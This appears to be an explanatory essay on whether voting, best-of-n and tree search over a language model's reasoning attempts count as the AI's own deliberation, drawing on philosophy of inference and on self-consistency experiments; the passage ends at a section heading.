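# Voting, best-of-n and tree search over an AI's reasoning: is the selection part of its own deliberation?

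## How a model produces one line of reasoning, and why systems produce many

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it is given. When asked a hard question, a current model usually writes out some reasoning before its answer. Many AI systems have the model do this several times for the same question. A second, much simpler program then counts the answers, scores the attempts or cuts some of them short, and the user sees one result. The best-known versions are voting, best-of-n and tree search. Engineers use them because they often improve accuracy. They also raise the philosophical question of whether the selection is part of the AI's own thinking or something that people and programs do to its output afterwards.

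Company descriptions lean towards the first answer. In August 2025 Google released Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models for subscribers to its AI Ultra plan. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) begins its technical explanation by comparing Deep Think to people, who "explore different angles, weigh potential solutions, and refine a final answer". According to Google, Deep Think generates many ideas at once and considers them simultaneously. Weighing solutions is close to what philosophers mean by deliberation, which is roughly considering alternatives to decide what to believe or do. Whether the word fits Deep Think or a similar system depends on what happens between the question and the answer.

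### One token at a time

Without the software around it, a trained model is a neural network. It works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network takes the text so far, which at the start is the prompt, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities, so a single run of the network yields only a probability for each possible next token.

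A few lines of ordinary code then draw one token at random according to the probabilities, add it to the end of the text, and run the network again on the longer text. They repeat these steps until they draw a token that marks the end.

The person running the system can adjust how random the draw is, with a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the network's score for token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

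$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at $T = 1$. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to about 78%, 20% and 2%, while raising it to 2 gives 47%, 33% and 19%. Temperature changes how often the model picks the lower-ranked tokens, but not their ranking. As the temperature approaches zero, the model picks the top token every time, so the same prompt gives the same text on every run, apart from occasional rounding differences in the hardware. Temperature is only one of the available controls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) lists ten decoding methods, which are rules for turning the network's output into text.

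At any ordinary temperature, the same prompt produces different texts on different runs. Even if the top token had a 98% chance at every step, a 200-token text would consist entirely of top tokens less than 2% of the time. Most departures from the top token are harmless, such as one synonym in place of another. But every token the code draws becomes part of the input for all later ones, so a single draw at a critical point can make the rest of the text completely different.

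A model uses this same procedure to write its chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before its answer. Writing the steps down helps because a number worked out early is then in the text, where the network can use it later. Relying on that number does harm when it is wrong. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a recurring pattern in which the steps after an early error build on it while staying coherent with one another. It also warns against treating the written chain as a record of how the model reached its answer, since a fluent explanation can be causally disconnected from the answer that follows it. This matters for any method that selects attempts by their reasoning.

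### The outer loop and the checker

An attempt is one complete chain of thought together with its final answer. A system can make many attempts and stop a bad one early, since nothing in the network prevents either. The outer loop, an ordinary program that calls the network repeatedly, decides how many attempts to make, when to stop one, and which attempts or steps to keep.

The outer loop often relies on a checker, which scores an attempt or a step. Some checkers are reward models, separate networks trained to score the quality of text. In other systems, the same network that wrote the attempt judges it in response to a new prompt. For computer code the checker may be a test suite, and for formal mathematics a proof checker, neither of which involves a language model.

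Cai and colleagues make a similar distinction across the whole field. They use "reasoning" to mean proposing candidate next steps, which is the language model's job. They use "process control" to mean shaping or gating those proposals and choosing whether to commit to a line, verify it, branch, roll back or abstain. They argue that many failures usually blamed on weak reasoning are really failures of control. Whether or not they are right about that, the division describes much working software. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, systems in which a language model edits and tests software. Their control structures ranged from a fixed sequence of stages with no feedback to a full tree search that passes scores back up the branches. He identified five basic loop types, including retrying with several attempts and searching a tree,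 and 11 of the 13 agents combined more than one type.

The software around a network can greatly change how capable the network appears. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model a headline score of 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026), the foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% for the same model with its standard test software, and 99.9% only with an adapter for the provider. The gap may have nothing to do with choosing among attempts, but it shows that a score measures the network and its software together.

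### Five attempts at one problem

A coat costs 80 euros. The shop takes 25% off, and then a further 10% off the reduced price. What does the coat cost now? The answer is 54 euros. Here are five invented attempts like those a modest language model might produce from this one prompt at an ordinary temperature.

| Attempt | Chain of thought | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. 10% of 60 is 6, which leaves 54. | 54 |
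| 2 | 25% and 10% make 35%. 35% of 80 is 28, which leaves 52. | 52 |
| 3 | 25% of 80 is 20, which leaves 60. 10% of 80 is 8, which leaves 52. | 52 |
| 4 | 25% and 10% make 35%. 35% of 80 is 26, which leaves 54. | 54 |
| 5 | 80 times 0.75 is 60. 60 times 0.9 is 54. | 54 |

Attempts 1 and 5 are sound. Attempts 2 and 3 contain different mistakes but arrive at the same wrong number. Attempt 4 starts with the same mistake as attempt 2 and then gets the multiplication wrong, but the two errors happen to cancel, so its answer is right.

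Drawing more attempts raises the chance that at least one is right. Suppose the network's true rate of right answers on this problem is 60%. A system that draws five independent attempts then has a $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%, chance of getting at least one right answer. Researchers call this chance coverage, and it does little for the user until something selects the right answer. Drawing more attempts also helps only with errors that vary between attempts. Cai and colleagues point out that additional sampling can reduce random variation while leaving a shared systematic error unchanged. If a network added the two percentages every time, it would keep doing so through a thousand attempts, and coverage would rise only through lucky slips like the one in attempt 4.

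Voting, which researchers call self-consistency, takes the five final answers, finds three 54s and two 52s, and returns 54. The network computes the five attempts, and the program extracts the last number from each and counts how often each number appears. The count doesn't depend on the steps, so attempt 4 has the same weight as attempt 1. Without attempt 4, the vote would be tied at two each.

Best-of-n has a checker score each of the five attempts and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the checker is a reward model that gives them 0.88, 0.15, 0.31, 0.22 and 0.93. The program compares the five numbers, returns attempt 5 with its reasoning unchanged, and discards the other four. The network that generated the attempts has no part in this selection unless it is also the checker, in which case it runs again on each attempt to produce the scores. Checkers make mistakes, so the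 scores may be wrong.

Tree search would start selecting before the five attempts were complete. The program would have the network generate first steps, which would include two basic openings: take the first discount and get 60, or add the percentages and get 35%. If a checker scores the second opening poorly, the program drops it, and the network never writes attempts 2 and 4. The program then has the network continue from 60. If the continuation takes 10% of 80, as attempt 3 does, and scores poorly, the program goes back to 60 and has the network generate another. The network therefore generates the possible next steps, and also scores them when it serves as its own checker. The program stores all the partial chains and determines which to extend and when to go back.

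In the plain version of this last method, no single run of the network tries something, sees that it is a dead end and reconsiders, though it is natural to describe the AI as doing so. When the program returns to 60, it gives the network a text that ends at 60, with no trace of the abandoned branch. Voting and best-of-n also keep the attempts separate, so the run that produced attempt 5 had no access to the first four. Only the outer loop brings all five together, and in voting it compares only their numerical answers.

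### What the companies disclose

Deep Think may work differently from all three. Google's announcement describes the model as "revising or combining different ideas over time", which goes beyond picking one attempt and deleting the rest. It also mentions new reinforcement learning techniques (training by reward) that encourage the model to use its extended reasoning paths, so the network may now be trained to do some of what an outer loop would otherwise do. Neither the announcement nor the official description of the model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), gives the number of paths or the rule for getting one answer from them. The model card has only one sentence on the subject, which states that parallel thinking and reinforcement learning serve "to test multiple hypotheses at once". *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*, from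 the news site The Decoder, likened the mode to self-consistency and to tree-of-thought, a form of tree search. That is a reasonable guess, but the two methods work very differently, and Google's description fits either.

The same model card shows how hard it is to say what counts as one attempt. On the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, it reports scores of 60.7% for Deep Think and 16.7% for OpenAI's o3. A note on method explains that the Deep Think score comes from single attempts, while the scores taken from MathArena, an outside testing site, are best of 32. Each single attempt by Deep Think already contained parallel lines of thought, in a number that Google has not given, so the comparison may handicap Deep Think less than it appears to. The count of attempts reflects the outside testers' selection but not the selection inside the product.

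Later Google documents add little. When the Gemini 3 version came out in December 2025, Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, credited its benchmark scores to "advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously", but gave no comparison that would separate the effect of the parallel paths from that of a better network. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, which announced the next upgrade, covers test scores and scientific uses and doesn't mention parallel reasoning. Neither does the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Deep Think*, which describes Deep Think only as a specialized reasoning mode built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's public index, *Model cards*, has entries up to November 2026, including one for Gemini 4 Argon, but the only card devoted to Deep Think is still the one from August 2025.

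OpenAI has put parallel work into a product more openly, with a GPT-6 Pro feature that it began rolling out in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Begins Rolling Out Parallel Agents to Eligible ChatGPT Pro Users* (2026) describes a feature that sends one request to several agents, which work on it concurrently, and lets the user inspect their results at the end. The user may therefore do at least some of the weighing, and that part would not be the model's deliberation.

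For Anthropic's Claude models, the difficulty is access. Rombaut had to leave Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent, out of his study of working coding agents because the company distributes it as a compiled program without publishing the source code. He excluded GitHub Copilot Workspace, Windsurf and Cursor's AI backend for much the same reason. An outsider can watch what these products do but can't tell which decisions the network makes and which the surrounding program makes.

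So nobody outside the companies can say whether "weigh" accurately describes what the best-known products do or flatters them. The question can be more precise for the three basic methods, which researchers have published in full. Suppose an outer loop holds five attempts to work out the price of a coat, each produced without access to the others. The program discards four and returns the fifth. The question is whether the agent has deliberated or something else has chosen among its outputs.

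## What philosophers require of deliberation

Nearly everything philosophers have written about deliberation concerns people. Their accounts differ mainly in how much a thinker has to do for the thinking to count as deliberation. One of the strictest requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion, while under one of the most lenient, a lioness choosing her prey can count. Much of this literature is about inference, a single step from premises to a conclusion. Deliberation is longer and usually contains many inferences. Most of the classic examples are about action, but deliberation can also be about what to believe, as when someone works out the price of a coat.

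### Aristotle on deliberating about means

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle restricts deliberation to matters that are in our power and whose outcome is uncertain. Nobody deliberates, for example, about whether the side and the diagonal of a square have a common measure. He also holds that we deliberate about means and not about ends. A doctor takes healing as the end and deliberates about how to achieve it.

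On Aristotle's account, the deliberator works backwards from an end. If several means would achieve it, he considers which would do so most easily and best. If there is only one, he looks for what would bring that about, and continues back until he reaches something he can do himself. If a step is impossible, for example because it requires money that nobody will provide, he gives up that line. Aristotle compares this to solving a geometry problem by working back from the finished figure to the first line to draw.

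For Aristotle, deliberation is a search in which the deliberator compares options where the path branches and abandons dead ends. The goal comes from outside the search, so an AI system isn't disqualified just because a user chose its problem. But Aristotle also assumes that the deliberator wants the goal, which is harder to say of a program.

Aristotle later adds that a person who arrives at the right thing to do through a false premise has not deliberated well. Attempt 4 at the coat problem is such a case, since it gave the right price only because two mistakes cancelled out. Anyone who accepts Aristotle's condition will want a selection method that can distinguish attempt 4 from attempt 1.

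### Boghossian's Taking Condition

Paul Boghossian (2014) gives the most influential of the strict modern accounts. It covers inference, meaning reasoning with beliefs, and sets aside reasoning about action. Its central requirement, the Taking Condition, is that someone who infers a conclusion must take the premises to support it and draw the conclusion for that reason.

Boghossian illustrates what this excludes with a depressive in the style of Woody Allen. Whenever this man thinks he is having fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. His gloomy thought depends on the content of the cheerful one. But he doesn't treat his fun as evidence of suffering, so he has only associated the two judgements, without inferring one from the other.

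Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, defends the condition by considering why we care about inference. When you infer, you make the premises your reason for believing the conclusion. Other people can then assess that reason and hold you responsible for how well you reasoned. Your digestion can also work well or badly, but nobody holds you responsible for it, because you don't control it. Since you can be responsible for your inferences, inferring must be something you do.

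He applies this to a scale of cases. At the top is a person who considers a premise, wonders what follows from it, sees that a conclusion does, and knows why. Near the bottom is a boy playing hide and seek, who sees a girl's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that she must be hiding behind a different one. The boy has no conscious thought about what supports what. Boghossian answers that he still takes the premise to support the conclusion, but tacitly, as a rule or a long-term plan can guide someone who isn't thinking about it. He excludes the unconscious computations of the visual system and the apparent inferences of animals and machines. He discusses machines only briefly, writing that we don't hold them responsible for their reasoning, but at best their designers, builders or users. This is about whom people blame, and it would need a supporting argument about control before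 it could settle anything about a particular system.

Wright (2012) argues for dropping the condition. He also points out that people often infer from a supposition, or even from a claim they think is false, to see what follows, and they needn't end up believing the result. Similarly, an attempt that an outer loop discards is more like a line of thought someone follows without yet accepting it than a belief someone held and gave up.

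This requirement also threatens a regress. If you need an inference to find out that your premises support your conclusion, that inference needs its own act of taking, and you never get started. Boghossian replies that in basic cases people don't infer the support but simply see it, in a vivid intellectual impression. They also don't need a further inference to act on what they see. A tennis player can intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, and then do so without inferring which to hit. So even on this strict account, reasoning rests on something the thinker hasn't reasoned out.

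### Less demanding accounts of inference

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, start from psychology and require less. Suppose you are so absorbed in Descartes that you don't consciously notice your apartment door opening. A moment later you find yourself believing that your roommate is home. In the past your landlord has come in more often than your roommate, but you know he is abroad. Habit would have led you to believe it was the landlord. Your mind had to combine two pieces of information to conclude that it was your roommate, and it did so without conscious reasoning.

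They also cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds. The experimenters then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, hidden between masking images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made participants quicker to process "q", but flashing "q" did not make them quicker to process "p". That result fits a rule of logic, which works in only one direction, better than an association between the two, which would presumably have worked in both.

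The basic unit of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account is the bare inferential transition, such as going from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow." It has three conditions. Both thoughts must have parts that combine as words do in a sentence. A rule built into the architecture of the mind must take the thinker from one thought to the other because of that structure, whatever the thoughts are about. And nothing else may intervene to cause the step. The thinker needn't represent the rule or approve of it. Steps that the thinker is also disposed to endorse are called rich inferential transitions.

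According to them, you can recognize an inference in practice because evidence can change it. If you learned that bananas were really red and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, you would stop concluding that something is yellow because it is a banana. An association is broken only by experience, such as repeatedly meeting one of the paired items without the other, and not by evidence.

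Following a rule is not enough for inference on this account. The early stages of perception also follow rules, but Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum deny that those stages make inferences. So an outer loop doesn't make an inference just because it always applies its rule.

Cameron Buckner's account is more lenient still. He wants to cover animals and infants, who have no language, so he treats inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp boundary between the two. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) retells his main example, which concerns lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kick can be deadly, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed is safe to attack. A lioness who sees one judges that the scene is relevantly like earlier ones, and acts on that judgement. She doesn't apply a logical rule or consider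 whether her evidence supports her conclusion. Buckner counts the step as an inference because she reads an ambiguous cue flexibly, according to the context.

A trained checker that scores an attempt by its resemblance to good solutions might plausibly meet Buckner's standard. It is much less likely to meet Boghossian's. Whether it meets Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's would depend on what happens inside the network.

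### Why not every step can be deliberate

Aristotle said that if we were always deliberating, we would go on for ever. We settle some questions by perception, such as whether the thing in front of us is bread. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder have developed a similar idea into a systematic argument that people can think and act for reasons without deliberating.

1. Deliberating, about belief or about action, is itself a voluntary activity.
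2. People perform voluntary activities for reasons.
3. Suppose that people do things for reasons only by virtue of some act of deliberation.
4. Then they deliberate for reasons only by virtue of a further act of deliberation, which in turn needs another, and so on without end.
5. People do deliberate for reasons, and nobody has an endless series of deliberations to draw on. So the supposition in step 3 is false.
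6. There must therefore be processes, neither deliberative nor voluntary, by which people think and act for reasons, and these processes generate ordinary deliberation.

Arpaly and Schroeder argue that weakening step 3, so that the deliberation can lie in the past or be one that the person could have carried out but didn't, also leads to regresses or related problems. They conclude that unreflective processes are everywhere once we know to look for them. Deliberation is very valuable in difficult situations, but people deliberate using the same unreflective capacities that deliberation strengthens.

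Someone comparing two flats might think about the rent, then the commute, then decide that the noise matters more than either, and then decide that she has thought enough. If she had to deliberate before each of these steps, she would never take the first, because that deliberation would have steps of its own.

The argument is about people, but it also answers the objection that an outer loop's selection can't be deliberation because nothing in the system reflects on each choice. Requiring such reflection would rule out all human deliberation too, because at some point one consideration has to seem weightier to the thinker than another without further thought about whether it is.

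The unreflective processes that Arpaly and Schroeder have in mind respond to reasons, so their argument doesn't extend to a coin toss, which is unreflective but responds to none. Their argument is also compatible with the view that deliberation needs some reflection, but not at every step. Whether counting answers or comparing scores is more like the coin toss or the quick human judgement depends on what determines the count or the scores.

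### Strawson on thoughts that just come

Galen Strawson (2003), in *Mental ballistics*, takes a more radical view, based partly on what thinking feels like to him. You can set your mind to a problem, keep your attention on it and bring it back when it wanders. Strawson thinks this preparation is nearly all there is to mental action. After that you wait, and the thought arrives or it doesn't. In passages quoted by Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, he compares the thought's arrival to a dart entering the board after someone throws it, and to a tree growing after someone plants it. The person acts only in throwing the dart or planting the tree.

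Strawson extends this to the weighing of reasons. "The play of pros and cons is automatic", he writes in a passage that Wu discusses in *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*. He thinks most decisions are a kind of rational reflex, though he allows that some may involve a genuine act of commitment.

His description of a person fits a language model well, since someone sets up the problem and the text comes. If he is right, the fact that a network's attempts simply arrive can't count against it, because human thoughts do too. His view also removes an easy way of distinguishing human selection from mechanical selection, since human selection would mostly not be an action either.

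Seli disputes both halves of the case. Seli argues that the feeling of waiting for thoughts is poor evidence because Strawson's beliefs may have produced it. A voluntary action and its result seem closer together in time than they are, and psychologists use this effect as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In an experiment by Lynn and colleagues, the effect was weaker in people who had read essays against free will. So a person convinced that thinking is passive might well come to experience it as passive. The experiment used physical actions, so it supports the point about thought only by analogy.

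Seli also objects that Strawson demands too much control. Strawson seems to deny that producing a thought is an action, on the grounds that we can do it only by doing something else first. But raising an arm also depends on nerves and muscles that work by themselves once triggered. If indirect control isn't enough for action, hardly any bodily movement is an action. It would be equally unreasonable to require that a thinker know the exact thought in advance, since someone who already had 152 in mind wouldn't need to divide 1,216 by 8. Seli instead counts the results of thinking as actions that we perform indirectly.

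Wu adds that Strawson's argument also undermines the exceptions he allows. Preparing to think involves picturing key words and rehearsing inferences, and these come just as automatically as the thoughts they prepare for. Wu's solution is that the same activity can be automatic in some respects and controlled in others. A pianist who has mastered a piece controls which piece she plays, but her finger movements are automatic. Similarly, if the right axiom occurs to a mathematics student in an exam because she intends to solve the problem, she controls her thinking, even though she didn't pick the axiom from a list of the thousands of propositions in her memory. If lines for a song about set theory had occurred to her instead, that would have been something that merely happened to her.

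Seli's and Wu's replies both depend on an intention that guides what comes to mind. Neither reply settles what would serve as that intention in an AI system. It could be the user's prompt, something in the network, or the program around the network.

### Shepherd on control over deciding

Wu is willing to grant Strawson that the final moment of decision may not be under our control. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, tries to show that it is under our control. With six seconds left in a 1987 basketball final, Magic Johnson had an open shot and decided not to take it. When he did shoot, a few seconds later, his intention to make a hook shot guided his body. But while he was still deciding, he intended only to decide what to do, and an intention that open can't steer anyone towards one option.

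Shepherd answers by treating deliberation as a skill. A good dancer who intends only to dance will still swivel her hips at the right moment, because she hears the music and has practised the movements. A deliberator has a repertoire too, and forming an intention is part of it, along with imagining, comparing and hypothesising. While she deliberates, her attention moves over the options and the reasons for them. When she recognises that one plan is good enough, she settles on it, and the decision gets its content from that recognition.

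He also describes a system that can form and recombine thoughts, but in which an internal trigger sets them off at random. He argues that such a system could never deliberate, only mind-wander. Deliberation has a goal, and the deliberator looks for whatever bears on it. If a man choosing between whole and skimmed milk forgets his promise to stop buying whole milk, he has deliberated badly, because he missed something that mattered to his choice.

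Random draws alone don't put a language model in this position, because the probabilities at each step depend on the problem and the text so far. But Shepherd's example does show that producing a variety of thoughts is not enough for deliberation, since something also has to use them in pursuit of the goal.

### Dennett's generator and selector

The philosophical model closest to an outer loop comes from the debate about free will. Libertarians in that debate believe that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism, so they need a place for chance that doesn't make our choices arbitrary. Dennett (1978), who was not a libertarian himself, offered them one in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want*.

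Dennett begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that invention takes two: "The one makes up combinations; the other one chooses". According to Valéry, what we call genius is mostly the chooser's readiness to see the value of what the other has produced. Dennett puts both roles inside one person. When someone faces an important decision, a generator in her produces a series of considerations, and which ones it produces is partly undetermined. She immediately rejects some as irrelevant, perhaps unconsciously. She reasons with the rest, and if she is reasonable, they explain her final decision.

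In Dennett's example, Jones is finishing her dissertation and has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. She thinks of considerations A to F, such as salary, students, colleagues and teaching load, and accepts the Swarthmore job based on them. She then thinks of consideration G, which would have made her choose Chicago. If chance determined whether she thought of G in time, nobody could have predicted her choice, even with complete knowledge of her beliefs and desires. Either choice would still have made sense afterwards, because she would have had reasons for it.

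Dennett gives six arguments for the model. First, the agent's intelligence makes the difference, because the agent's assessment determines which chance events matter. Second, chance does no harm because it comes before the assessment, whereas he thinks it would be insane to want a coin toss after the reasoning was over. Third, generating and testing options is an efficient way to decide when time is short. Fourth, moral education can influence which considerations are likely to occur to someone without fixing them. Fifth, the model accounts for authorship, because we take more credit for finding a proof in geometry than for getting a long division right. Sixth, it includes decisions about the deliberation itself, above all the decision that one has thought enough.

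He then admits that the model doesn't need real indeterminism. A generator whose output merely lacks a pattern would work as well, and he gives the example of the random number generators in computers, which are deterministic. This helps the comparison with AI, because the model doesn't require the randomness in a system's draws to be genuine.

Libertarians have generally not accepted Dennett's proposal. A common complaint is that it puts the indeterminism in the wrong place. Once A to F have occurred to Jones, her reasoning settles the matter, and she had no control over whether G would occur to her too. A related worry is about luck. If two people have exactly the same character and history but only one thinks of G in time, neither deserves credit or blame for the difference. Critics also cite Dennett's concession that a deterministic generator would work equally well, and argue that chance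 therefore adds nothing to anyone's freedom.

These objections are serious for an account of free will, but much weaker against the claim that Jones deliberated. She can be unlucky in what occurs to her and still weigh it well. Similarly, a system can weigh its five attempts well even if none of them happens to be correct.

The more important difference between Jones and an outer loop is what the selector receives. Jones receives considerations and combines the ones she keeps into a single piece of reasoning, whereas an outer loop often receives complete attempts, each with its own conclusion, and may keep only one. Jones also does the selecting herself. Valéry's two could just as well be a writer and an editor, in which case the choosing would not be the writer's own thought.

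### Do language models infer at all?

The question of selection arises only if a network's attempts contain reasoning to select. Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang have argued that language models don't think. Gottlieb and colleagues present the argument as having two premises. The first is that if language models think, they are rational, meaning that most of their inferences are correct. The second is that if they think, they are not rational, because they would reason from premises about statistical patterns among words, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world.

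Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that a thinker must be rational, because bad reasoning is still reasoning and therefore thinking. A mathematics teacher who marks a student's inference as wrong doesn't conclude that the student made no inference. But Gottlieb and colleagues also conclude that if language models think, they probably only associate.

They reach this conclusion by applying Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's test of whether reasons can change a transition between thoughts. They consider four ways of changing what a model does. Further training on text weakens an association by showing one item without the other. Training on human ratings resembles conditioning with reward and punishment. Changing the temperature is like stimulating a brain with electrodes, and shows nothing about how the thoughts were connected before. The fourth way, talking to the model, does look like giving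 it reasons. But they argue that a reason can move a thinker only if she believes it, that a model's beliefs would have to be in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that conversation doesn't change the weights.

The last step is the weakest. Gottlieb and colleagues count momentary judgements as thoughts, alongside standing beliefs. A premise in the prompt might produce something like a momentary judgement in the network's temporary activity without changing its weights. Their argument deals only with standing beliefs, so it doesn't rule this out. People can also reason from a premise that they forget within minutes.

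Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think whether language models reason depends largely on the account of reasoning one starts from. The case that they do remains weak on accounts like Boghossian's, which require a thinker with attitudes of its own, but is getting stronger on less demanding accounts. They describe a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that researchers trained to trace the values of variables through simple programs. It developed a general procedure that worked whatever the variables were. This is close to a bare inferential transition, although it is unclear whether the network's internal states have the sentence-like structure that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum require. In models trained on ordinary text, researchers have found a general mechanism for syllogisms, but a model's knowledge of the world can override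 it when a valid conclusion is false.

They also report evidence that supports the warning from Cai and colleagues about written chains of thought. Whether the written steps are valid can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, and some models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. So a checker may assess the written argument well without assessing what produced the answer.

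Even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right, selection could still respond to reasons in one sense, as a proof checker does when it separates valid proofs from invalid ones, whether or not their author was thinking. It would not follow that the whole system deliberates, because a part can do something that the whole does not. Gottlieb and colleagues note that seeing involves inference by the visual system, yet nobody says that the person who sees has inferred anything.

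### Four questions to ask of a method

No single account settles whether selection by an outer loop is deliberation, but the accounts' requirements overlap enough to suggest four questions to ask about any method. None of these philosophers proposed the questions as a test for software.

The question of comparison is whether the method compares alternatives. It comes from Aristotle, whose deliberator looks for the easiest and best of several means, and from Dennett's selector. Boghossian would give it little weight, since a single inference can be perfectly good even when there is no alternative to compare it with.

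The question of reasons is whether the selection responds to the reasoning itself or only to something that accompanies it, such as the final answer. This question comes mainly from Boghossian's Taking Condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum support a weaker version, in which the structure of the thoughts must cause the step but nobody has to appreciate why. Aristotle's remark about reaching the right result through a false premise also suggests that the reasoning matters as well as the answer.

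One feature of deliberation, which can be called carry-over, is that one attempt informs later thinking. Jones brings her considerations together before she decides, and Shepherd's deliberator adjusts her search as she goes. A process that produced alternatives in isolation and then picked one would lack carry-over.

Finally, there is the question of whether the selection applies the agent's own standards. Boghossian's requirement of responsibility and Dennett's interest in authorship both raise this question. Seli's discussion of Strawson helps by separating two senses in which something can be yours. You may own a television remote without its workings being part of you, whereas most people regard their ability to do arithmetic as part of themselves. A checker could belong in either sense to the network whose attempts it scores.

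Arpaly and Schroeder add a limit to the four questions. No thinker can reflect on every step, so a method doesn't fail any of the questions merely because its selection is automatic.

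## Voting over final answers

Self-consistency looks less like thinking than the other selection methods do. It is also the easiest to analyse, because the outer loop only counts final answers and needs no checker.

### The method and the original experiments

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed voting as a replacement for greedy decoding, in which the program takes the network's top token at every step and accepts whatever answer results. Their procedure has three steps:

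1. Give the network the question after a few worked examples with written reasoning. For arithmetic, the researchers wrote eight examples by hand.
2. Draw several attempts at a temperature above zero, so that they differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each attempt, which for arithmetic is the first number after the words "The answer is", and return the answer that occurs most often.

If there are $m$ attempts and $a_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$, the program returns

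$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if attempt $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. The sum is the number of votes for $a$, and "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes.

The chains of thought don't appear in this formula. Wang and colleagues treat a chain as one of many routes to an answer. The total probability that the network gives answer $a$ to question $q$ is the sum over every chain $r$ that could lead there:

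$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid q)$$

There are too many possible chains to list, but each answer's share of the vote estimates the combined probability of the chains that lead to it. This explains how voting can beat greedy decoding. The greedy chain may lead to 52 while many less probable chains lead to 54 and have a higher combined probability. Voting finds the answer that the network is most likely to give, which may be wrong.

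Wang and colleagues drew 40 attempts per question and averaged their results over ten runs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of their benchmarks. GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge, such as whether Albany, Georgia is the most populous US city called Albany.

| Model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, vote | StrategyQA, greedy | StrategyQA, vote |
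|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 | 53.3 | 54.9 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-001 | 14.6 | 23.4 | 56.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-3, code-davinci-002 | 60.1 | 78.0 | 73.4 | 79.8 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 | 75.3 | 81.6 |

These models are long obsolete, but their results are still informative. On GSM8K, voting added about 18 points for the two strongest models and only 3 for the weakest. It added nothing when a model had almost no ability to do the task. For example, when asked to join the last letters of four words, UL2 stayed at 0% and LaMDA at 8.2%. Most of the improvement usually came from the first five or ten attempts.

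Variety among the attempts also mattered. The researchers tried another vote, in which they shuffled the worked examples 40 times and took the greedy answer each time. LaMDA scored 19.2% on GSM8K this way, compared with 27.7% when they took the vote over 40 randomly sampled attempts.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" also tests a weighted vote, in which an attempt counts for more if the model was more likely to write it, after adjusting for length. With PaLM, the weighted vote scored 74.1% on GSM8K and the plain count scored 74.4%. The adjusted probabilities were quite close together, so they did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

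### Winning with less than half the votes

The classic argument for trusting a vote is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the jury grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

When there are two possible answers, voting works only if the network is right more than half the time, but when there are more, it can work even if the network is right less often. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, extended Condorcet's jury theorem to votes among many options, where the option with the most votes wins even without a majority. They proved that if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, the right option is the most likely winner, and its chance of winning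 approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

Suppose a network gives the right answer 40% of the time and three wrong answers 25%, 20% and 15% of the time. Any single attempt is more likely to be wrong than right. But in 100 attempts, the right answer gets about 40 votes on average and its closest rival about 25, because the errors are split among three answers. The chance that the right answer gets the most votes is then more than 95%.

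How quickly this effect appears depends on the gap between the top two answers. List and Goodin calculated that if each voter has a 40% chance of choosing the right option and 30%, 20% and 10% chances of choosing the others, the right option wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 87% with 101 and 98% with 301. If those chances are 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%, the right option wins only 48% of the time, even with 1,001 voters.

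### When the most common answer is wrong

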